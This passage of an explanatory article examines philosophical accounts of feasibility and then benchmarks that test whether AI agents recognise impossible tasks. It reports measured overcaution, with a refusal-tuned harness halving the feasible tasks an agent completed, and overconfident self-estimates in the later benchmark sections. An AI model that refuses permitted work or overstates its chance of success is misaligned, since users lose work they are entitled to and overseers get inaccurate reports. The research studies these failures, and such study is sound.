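What is fitting depends on the facts, not on the agent's beliefs. Suppose rescuers have good reason to think that ten trapped miners are alive, but the mine has collapsed and killed them all. It is rational for the rescuers to deliberate about how to save the miners, but saving them is not feasible.

This reliance on facts makes the safe a difficult case. An agent who decided to open the safe in one attempt would succeed one time in a million, so opening it is infeasible. An agent who decided to dial 482915 would reliably dial it, so dialing it is feasible. But if 482915 is the combination, dialing it *is* opening the safe. Feasibility therefore depends on how one describes the action. Southwood advises care with such descriptions when discussing political parties, and leaves open whether feasibility depends on what the agent knows.

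The account also has to distinguish Alarice from the lecturer. Southwood says Alarice is robustly disposed not to decide to play, but the lecturer, whom nothing would induce to dance, also seems robustly disposed not to decide to dance. The difference has to be that only one of them is psychologically incapable of making the decision. The incentive test was meant to make this distinction precise, and the appeal to deliberation doesn't provide another test for it.

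Another objection concerns agents under time pressure, who may be certain to fail if they stop to deliberate. Southwood answers that an outcome can be feasible even if it isn't feasible to reach it *by* careful deliberation.

### Only agents and their abilities

Silva (2023), in *The Philosophy of Feasibility*, objects to defining feasibility by the role it has in people's talk and thought. On that definition, feasibility itself would seem to change if people stopped using the word in that way. But whether a fish can escape from an orca doesn't depend on how people talk, or on whether there are any people. Southwood could reply that the way people talk only identifies the topic, and that the nature of deliberation determines which actions are feasible, but this reply would apply to the fish only if fish deliberate.

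Silva's alternative is that feasibility is nothing over and above agents and their abilities. To say that an outcome $X$ is feasible is to say that

$$\exists A:\; A \text{ can intentionally bring about } X$$

where $A$ is an agent, or a collection of agents, that actually exists. The restriction to actual agents matters because almost any outcome would be feasible for some imaginary agent with enough money and power. Silva's example is socialism. Its feasibility depends on who there is to bring it about, and on what they can do if they work together. The world's political elites and billionaires might be able to, while the existing networks of activists might not.

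The reduction explains why it can be feasible for someone to open the safe but not for the passer-by. Opening the safe is a feasible outcome because the owner knows the combination. Whether it is feasible for the passer-by depends on whether the passer-by can open it. Silva calls the analysis partial because a full one would need a theory of ability. The conditional analysis is one such theory, so the dispute about trying becomes a dispute about ability.

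The next table gives the verdicts on four cases. In the safe case, the agent has one attempt and doesn't know the combination.

| Account | Safe | 100 blindfolded bullseyes | Pianist who can't try | Lecturer who won't dance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | Only if the guess would be right | Only if the player's luck would hold | Feasible | Feasible |
| Probability given an attempt | Infeasible | Infeasible | Feasible | Feasible |
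| Incentives | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible if no incentive would work | Feasible if some incentive would work |
| Restricted possibility | Feasible | Feasible | Infeasible if nothing available would overcome her aversion | Infeasible if nothing available would create the will |
| Multivocal | Infeasible if the ignorance is fixed | Infeasible if the blindfold and lack of skill are fixed | Depends on whether her aversion is fixed | Depends on whether the unwillingness is fixed |
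| Deliberation | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible | Feasible if able to decide |

### A version that a program can compute

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, define a numerical measure of feasibility for agents that plan. Their *cumulative feasibility function*, $\kappa$, gives the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a goal from a given state without breaking a constraint on the way. Let $f_g(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ achieves the goal, and $f_c(x,a)$ the probability that it breaks no constraint. Then

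$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \Big[ f_g(x,a)\,f_c(x,a) + \big(1-f_g(x,a)\big)\,f_c(x,a) \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\kappa(x') \Big]$$

The first term is the chance that the agent succeeds now. The second is the chance that it neither succeeds nor fails now but succeeds later.

Suppose a robot has to cross an icy bridge. The three possible states are the near side, the far side (the goal) and the river (which breaks the constraint). On the near side, the robot can walk or crawl.

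| Action | Reaches the far side | Stays on the near side | Falls into the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Crawl | 30% | 65% | 5% |

On the far side $\kappa$ is 1, and in the river it is 0. Let $k$ be its value on the near side. The equation becomes

$$k = \max(0.7 + 0.1k,\;\; 0.3 + 0.65k)$$

A robot that always walks succeeds with probability $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.778. One that always crawls succeeds with probability $0.3/0.35$, or about 0.857, which is the solution. Walking is more likely to succeed at the next step, but crawling leads to six successes for every fall, while walking leads to only 3.5.

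A deadline can change the best policy. With one step left, the robot should walk, which gives it a 70% chance of success. With two steps left, it should still walk first, and its chance of success is 77%. With three, it should crawl first, and its chance is 80%.

If the robot could also wait safely on the near side, the equation would have a second, false solution, $k = 1$. The correct value is the least fixed point, which a program can find by starting from $k = 0$ and applying the equation repeatedly.

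Most planning methods for such environments maximize a sum of rewards. Ringstrom and Schrater avoid rewards because a total reward doesn't show which events the agent is likely to cause. Their method records when and where each policy is likely to succeed or fail, so a planner can join policies and calculate the chance that the whole sequence works. If several actions tie for the highest chance of success, the planner chooses the one expected to succeed soonest.

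Like the conditional-probability account, $\kappa$ doesn't depend on whether the agent is willing to act. But it is calculated for the best possible policy, which the agent might not follow. A robot programmed to always walk has a 77.8% chance of crossing, even though $\kappa$ is 0.857. The calculation also assumes that the agent can see the current state, so to represent the passer-by's ignorance, a modeller has to leave the safe's combination out of the state and give each guess a one-in-a-million chance of working. The equation can't settle whether an agent who can't try is able to act, because the modeller has to decide whether playing "Chopsticks" is one of Alarice's actions. If it is, $\kappa$ is close to 1, and if not, it is 0.

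### Where to draw the line

A number such as 0.857 still isn't enough to determine whether crossing the bridge is feasible. Ringstrom and Schrater use a yes-or-no indicator that counts a task as feasible whenever $\kappa$ is above 0. This is useful for discarding hopeless options early in planning, but it would count opening the safe with one guess as feasible. A threshold of 1 would be far too strict, since even a phone call can fail because the phone breaks.

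Stemplowska assumes a threshold of 50% for simplicity and leaves open whether it should be higher or lower. In one example, two people in separate rooms can save a life only by pressing buttons with the same number, and they can't communicate. With 1,000 buttons each, random choices match 0.1% of the time, and saving the life seems infeasible. With two buttons each, they match half the time, and it is much less clear whether saving the life is feasible. We can't tell by intuition at what number of buttons the task becomes feasible.

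Any threshold between 0 and 1 also makes the verdict depend on how one divides an activity into tasks. Suppose the threshold is 50%. Two independent tasks with a 70% chance of success are each feasible, but doing both has a 49% chance and is infeasible. Conversely, a shot that succeeds one time in eight is infeasible, but making it at least once in six independent attempts has a 55% chance and is feasible.

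A threshold derived from what is at stake would show whether an attempt is worth making, which is different from whether the agent can succeed. If an attempt costs $c$ whether or not it succeeds, and success is worth $B$, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above $c/B$. For a benefit of £1,000, this threshold is 0.1% if the attempt costs £1 and 60% if it costs £600. The robot has the same chance of crossing the bridge whether it carries a parcel or urgently needed medicine, although only the medicine may be worth the risk of losing the robot.

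Southwood proposes that the threshold is whatever probability makes an action a fitting object of deliberation, and allows it to vary with the stakes. This explains what the threshold is for but doesn't specify the probability. Southwood also objects to defining feasibility as what an agent can achieve at an acceptable cost, because high costs may be a reason not to deliberate about an action but don't make it an unfitting object of deliberation. The proposal therefore needs an explanation of why the stakes can affect what is feasible when costs can't.

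Gilabert and Lawford-Smith need no threshold, because their binary sense of feasibility excludes only what hard constraints rule out, and everything else is feasible to some degree. For an agent deciding what to do, the degree is usually more informative than a yes or no. But someone judging whether another person had a duty to act, or whether a machine meets its specification, may need a single answer. They then have to weigh the harm of calling a hopeless task feasible against the harm of giving up on one that could have succeeded. A search party that loses only an hour if it finds nobody can accept a much lower chance of success than a surgeon whose patient could live without the operation but would die if it failed.

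## How do tests of AI agents tell an infeasible task from a failed one?

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses an action, such as running a command or querying a database, and reads the result before choosing the next. Suppose someone asks such an agent to recover eleven deleted records, and it recovers five. If all eleven are on the disk, the agent has failed at a task it might have completed. If only five records existed, no agent could have recovered eleven, and the agent should have reported that the task was impossible. A benchmark that only counts completed tasks scores both runs as failures.

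### Feasibility as a property of the task

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, use the missing records as an example of an infeasible task. They call a task $\tau$ feasible, written $f(\tau) = 1$, if its requirements and the available environment support a "warranted completion"; otherwise $f(\tau) = 0$. Whether an agent completes the task is a separate quantity, $c(\tau, M, H)$, which also depends on the model $M$ and the *harness* $H$, the prompts and ordinary code that connect the model to its environment.

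The value of $f$ is the same for every agent, because its definition doesn't depend on what the agent knows or how well it reasons. A task can therefore be feasible even if every existing agent fails at it. This sense of feasible is close to what other fields call possible. Russell and Subramanian's definition depends on the agent's machine, so the same task can be infeasible under it.

The word "warranted" makes $f$ stricter than possibility in one respect, because a request that is too vague to justify any particular completion counts as infeasible. Suppose a customer who has ordered two shirts asks a shop's agent to exchange "the shirt". The agent can easily exchange either shirt, but it can't tell which one the customer means. As with the treasure and the monster, no single action is right in both cases. The agent could find out by asking, so Chen and colleagues' retail tests used only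 obstacles that asking the customer would not remove.

### Removing the tools a task needs

To test whether agents recognize infeasible tasks, researchers need a supply of tasks that really are infeasible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, generate them with an automatic method called FeasiGen. It starts from published tasks that each come with a fixed list of tools, $T$. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt each task. If all three succeed, using the sets of tools $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, FeasiGen treats the tools common to all three sets as critical and removes them from the list:

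$$T' = T \setminus (S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3)$$

For example, suppose one model pays a bill by looking up the amount in an email and then calling a payment tool, while the other two look it up in a database and then call the same tool. FeasiGen removes only the payment tool, which all three models use. It produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 original ones.

FeasiGen infers from three successful runs that every successful run would need the same tool. This is reasonable only if the set of tools is fixed. An agent that can search the web or install software might complete the task without that tool, so the task would still be feasible. The inference sometimes fails even with a fixed set. Two annotators examined 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, one of the remaining tools could do the same job, as when FeasiGen removed a dictionary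 but left a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have supplied.

### How often agents fail to stop

Cheng and colleagues told nine models to first judge whether the available tools were sufficient, and to reply STOP if they were not. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the four benchmarks the tasks came from.

| Model | Original tasks completed | Infeasible tasks on which it failed to stop |
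|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most original tasks but failed to stop on more than half of the infeasible tasks. Failing to stop also used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as stopping did.

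Pairs of models, one planning and the other carrying out the plan, stopped more reliably. The best pair failed to stop on only 2.6% of the infeasible tasks, while its planner, Qwen3.5-122B, failed to stop on 57.8% when working alone. But Cheng and colleagues gave the pairs only infeasible tasks. A system that always replied STOP would have had a perfect score, so this result doesn't show whether the pairs could recognize feasible tasks. For single models, Cheng and colleagues count wrongful stops together with other failures in an overall score, so their results don't show how often a model gave up on a feasible task.

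They also report that every model completed some of the infeasible tasks correctly, from 223 for GPT-5.5 to 678 for Qwen3.5-9B. These counts are hard to interpret, because for each model they equal the number of tasks on which it failed to stop. But the researchers inspected 100 of these cases, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that models may have memorized answers from the published benchmarks. If a model can answer correctly from memory, the task is possible without the tool, and is infeasible only under the test's instructions, which prohibited models from replacing missing tools with their own knowledge.

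### Recognizing an obstacle and acting on it

Chen and colleagues measure both kinds of error by keeping each original task, which the agent should complete, and building blocked versions, which it should abandon. In some blocked versions a prerequisite is missing, and in others the requirements conflict or are incomplete. In a third group, called traps, the obstacle appears only after the agent has started work. The blocked set has 96 computer terminal tasks and 96 retail customer service tasks. The main experiments use GPT-5.5 as the agent.

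To get full credit on a blocked task, the agent must identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, and formally abandon the task for the right reason. On 64 terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 cases but met the full standard in only 26, so recognizing that a task is blocked does not always make an agent stop.

Chen and colleagues then ran automatic searches for better harnesses, leaving the model unchanged. One rewarded only correct refusals, while another also rewarded completing feasible tasks. They tested the selected retail harnesses on 32 new blocked tasks and their 32 feasible counterparts.

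| Retail harness | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks completed | Feasible tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refusals-only search | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Selected for refusals | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Selected for refusals and completions | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Selecting harnesses for refusals alone did not help with new blocked tasks and more than halved the number of feasible tasks completed. The agent never formally abandoned a feasible retail task, so the lost completions were failures of some other kind. In the terminal, it abandoned 4.4% of feasible tasks with the harness selected for refusals alone and 0.7% with the one selected for both. Traps remained the hardest, and the agent did not correctly abandon any of the 11 new ones with any of the three retail harnesses.

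In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked the agent for the probability that each task could be completed. A random feasible task received a higher probability than a random blocked one about 86% of the time with the retail harness selected for refusals, and 83% of the time with the harness selected for both. The agent's stated probabilities therefore separated feasible from blocked tasks about equally well with either harness, yet it completed 9 feasible tasks with one and 19 with the other. Because the agent gave these probabilities outside its working runs, they may differ from the beliefs that guided its actions.

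In the retail setting, after one neutral request to reconsider, the agent corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones.

### When is a model able to do a task?

Since $f$ is the same for every agent, it can't show what a particular model can do. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis of ability to this question. They propose that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task, without assuming that models have intentions.

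One way to check whether a model attempted a task is to vary the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. This looks like an attempt at addition if the answer changes when 24 replaces 23 but stays the same when the question is reworded. If the prompt also tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer will still be 57 when the numbers change. In that case the first answer was correct but wasn't an attempt at addition, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

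A model's success also depends on *background conditions*, $B$, such as the wording of the prompt and the way a program selects the model's output. The analysis requires only that some set of conditions works:

$$M \text{ can do } X \;\Leftrightarrow\; \exists B:\; \text{under } B,\ M\text{'s attempts at } X \text{ reliably succeed}$$

The same conditions must work across many examples of the task, so a tester can't choose a different lucky prompt for each one.

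This analysis separates what a model can do from what it usually does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may make it comply less often but leave it just as likely to succeed when it does. A model behind a filter that blocks every harmful output keeps its general ability but can't use it in that deployment.

The analysis has trouble with a model trained to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try. Like Alarice, the pianist who can't try to play "Chopsticks", this model might succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to call it able to do the task. One repair is to call a model able only if some action is practically available to it and would lead to success if attempted. For a model that produces text, availability can be measured by the probability that the model outputs text that performs the action.

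### Can models predict their own success?

An agent that could predict its own failures could decline tasks or ask for help before wasting effort. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity it would have to estimate as

$$P(\text{an agent built on model } M \text{ succeeds at task } t \mid \text{the information available})$$

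The probability that an agent's own attempt will succeed can be very different from the probability that the task is feasible. If a task is well specified but extremely hard, the agent may be right to think that the task is almost certainly feasible and that its own attempt will almost certainly fail.

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 software tasks. After each attempt, a reviewer built on the same model estimated the chance that the proposed solution was correct.

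| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. A successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one only 51 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, at 53 to 64%, although the difference could be due to chance. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

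Agents' estimates of their chance of success often fell as they worked, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance at 17% on average, below its true success rate.

An agent that reasons well from poor predictions can still make poor decisions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. A contract makes money on average if the chance of success is above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of that chance, but the estimates were too high. After seeing the results of several contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and earned more, while GPT-4.1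 hardly changed and earned almost nothing.

Overconfidence also appears in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026). A model chose 87 open mathematical problems and gave itself an average chance of 61.7% of solving each. If those estimates had been accurate, it would have solved about 54, but it solved nine. The estimates were still useful for deciding what to try first, because when a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

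A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether it will succeed than its stated estimates. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) reports that internal signals recorded at the end of a question can separate questions the model will eventually solve from those it won't. These signals may partly reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than the limits of that model.

### What one failed run shows

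One genuine success shows that a task is feasible in the sense of $f$, but one failure does not show that it is infeasible. *HERA* (2026), which describes a benchmark of paired tasks, makes this point about failures explicitly. It runs a reference solution on the feasible version of each task. For the infeasible version, it identifies what prevents completion and checks whether any other permitted approach would work. In the example of the deleted records, a log showing that only five were ever created would be good evidence that recovering eleven is infeasible, whereas an agent's failure to find the other six would not.

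One failure is also weak evidence about the agent. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model may fail a test item because of random variation in its output, ambiguous wording or an error in how the test reads its answer. Repeated attempts help with random variation. *Blind Spots* (2026), for example, compares models' predictions with success rates estimated from several attempts at each task.

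Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. It will fail a single attempt 70% of the time but ten in a row only 2.8% of the time. If nothing is known about the agent beforehand, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures out of 100, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

Even 100 failures are evidence about only one model with one harness. On the conditional analysis, the model is able to do the task if its attempts would be reliable under some background conditions, so a tester would also have to consider other prompts and tools. These can make a large difference. When Chen and colleagues searched for a better terminal harness, the same model went from handling 29 of 64 blocked tasks correctly to handling 60.
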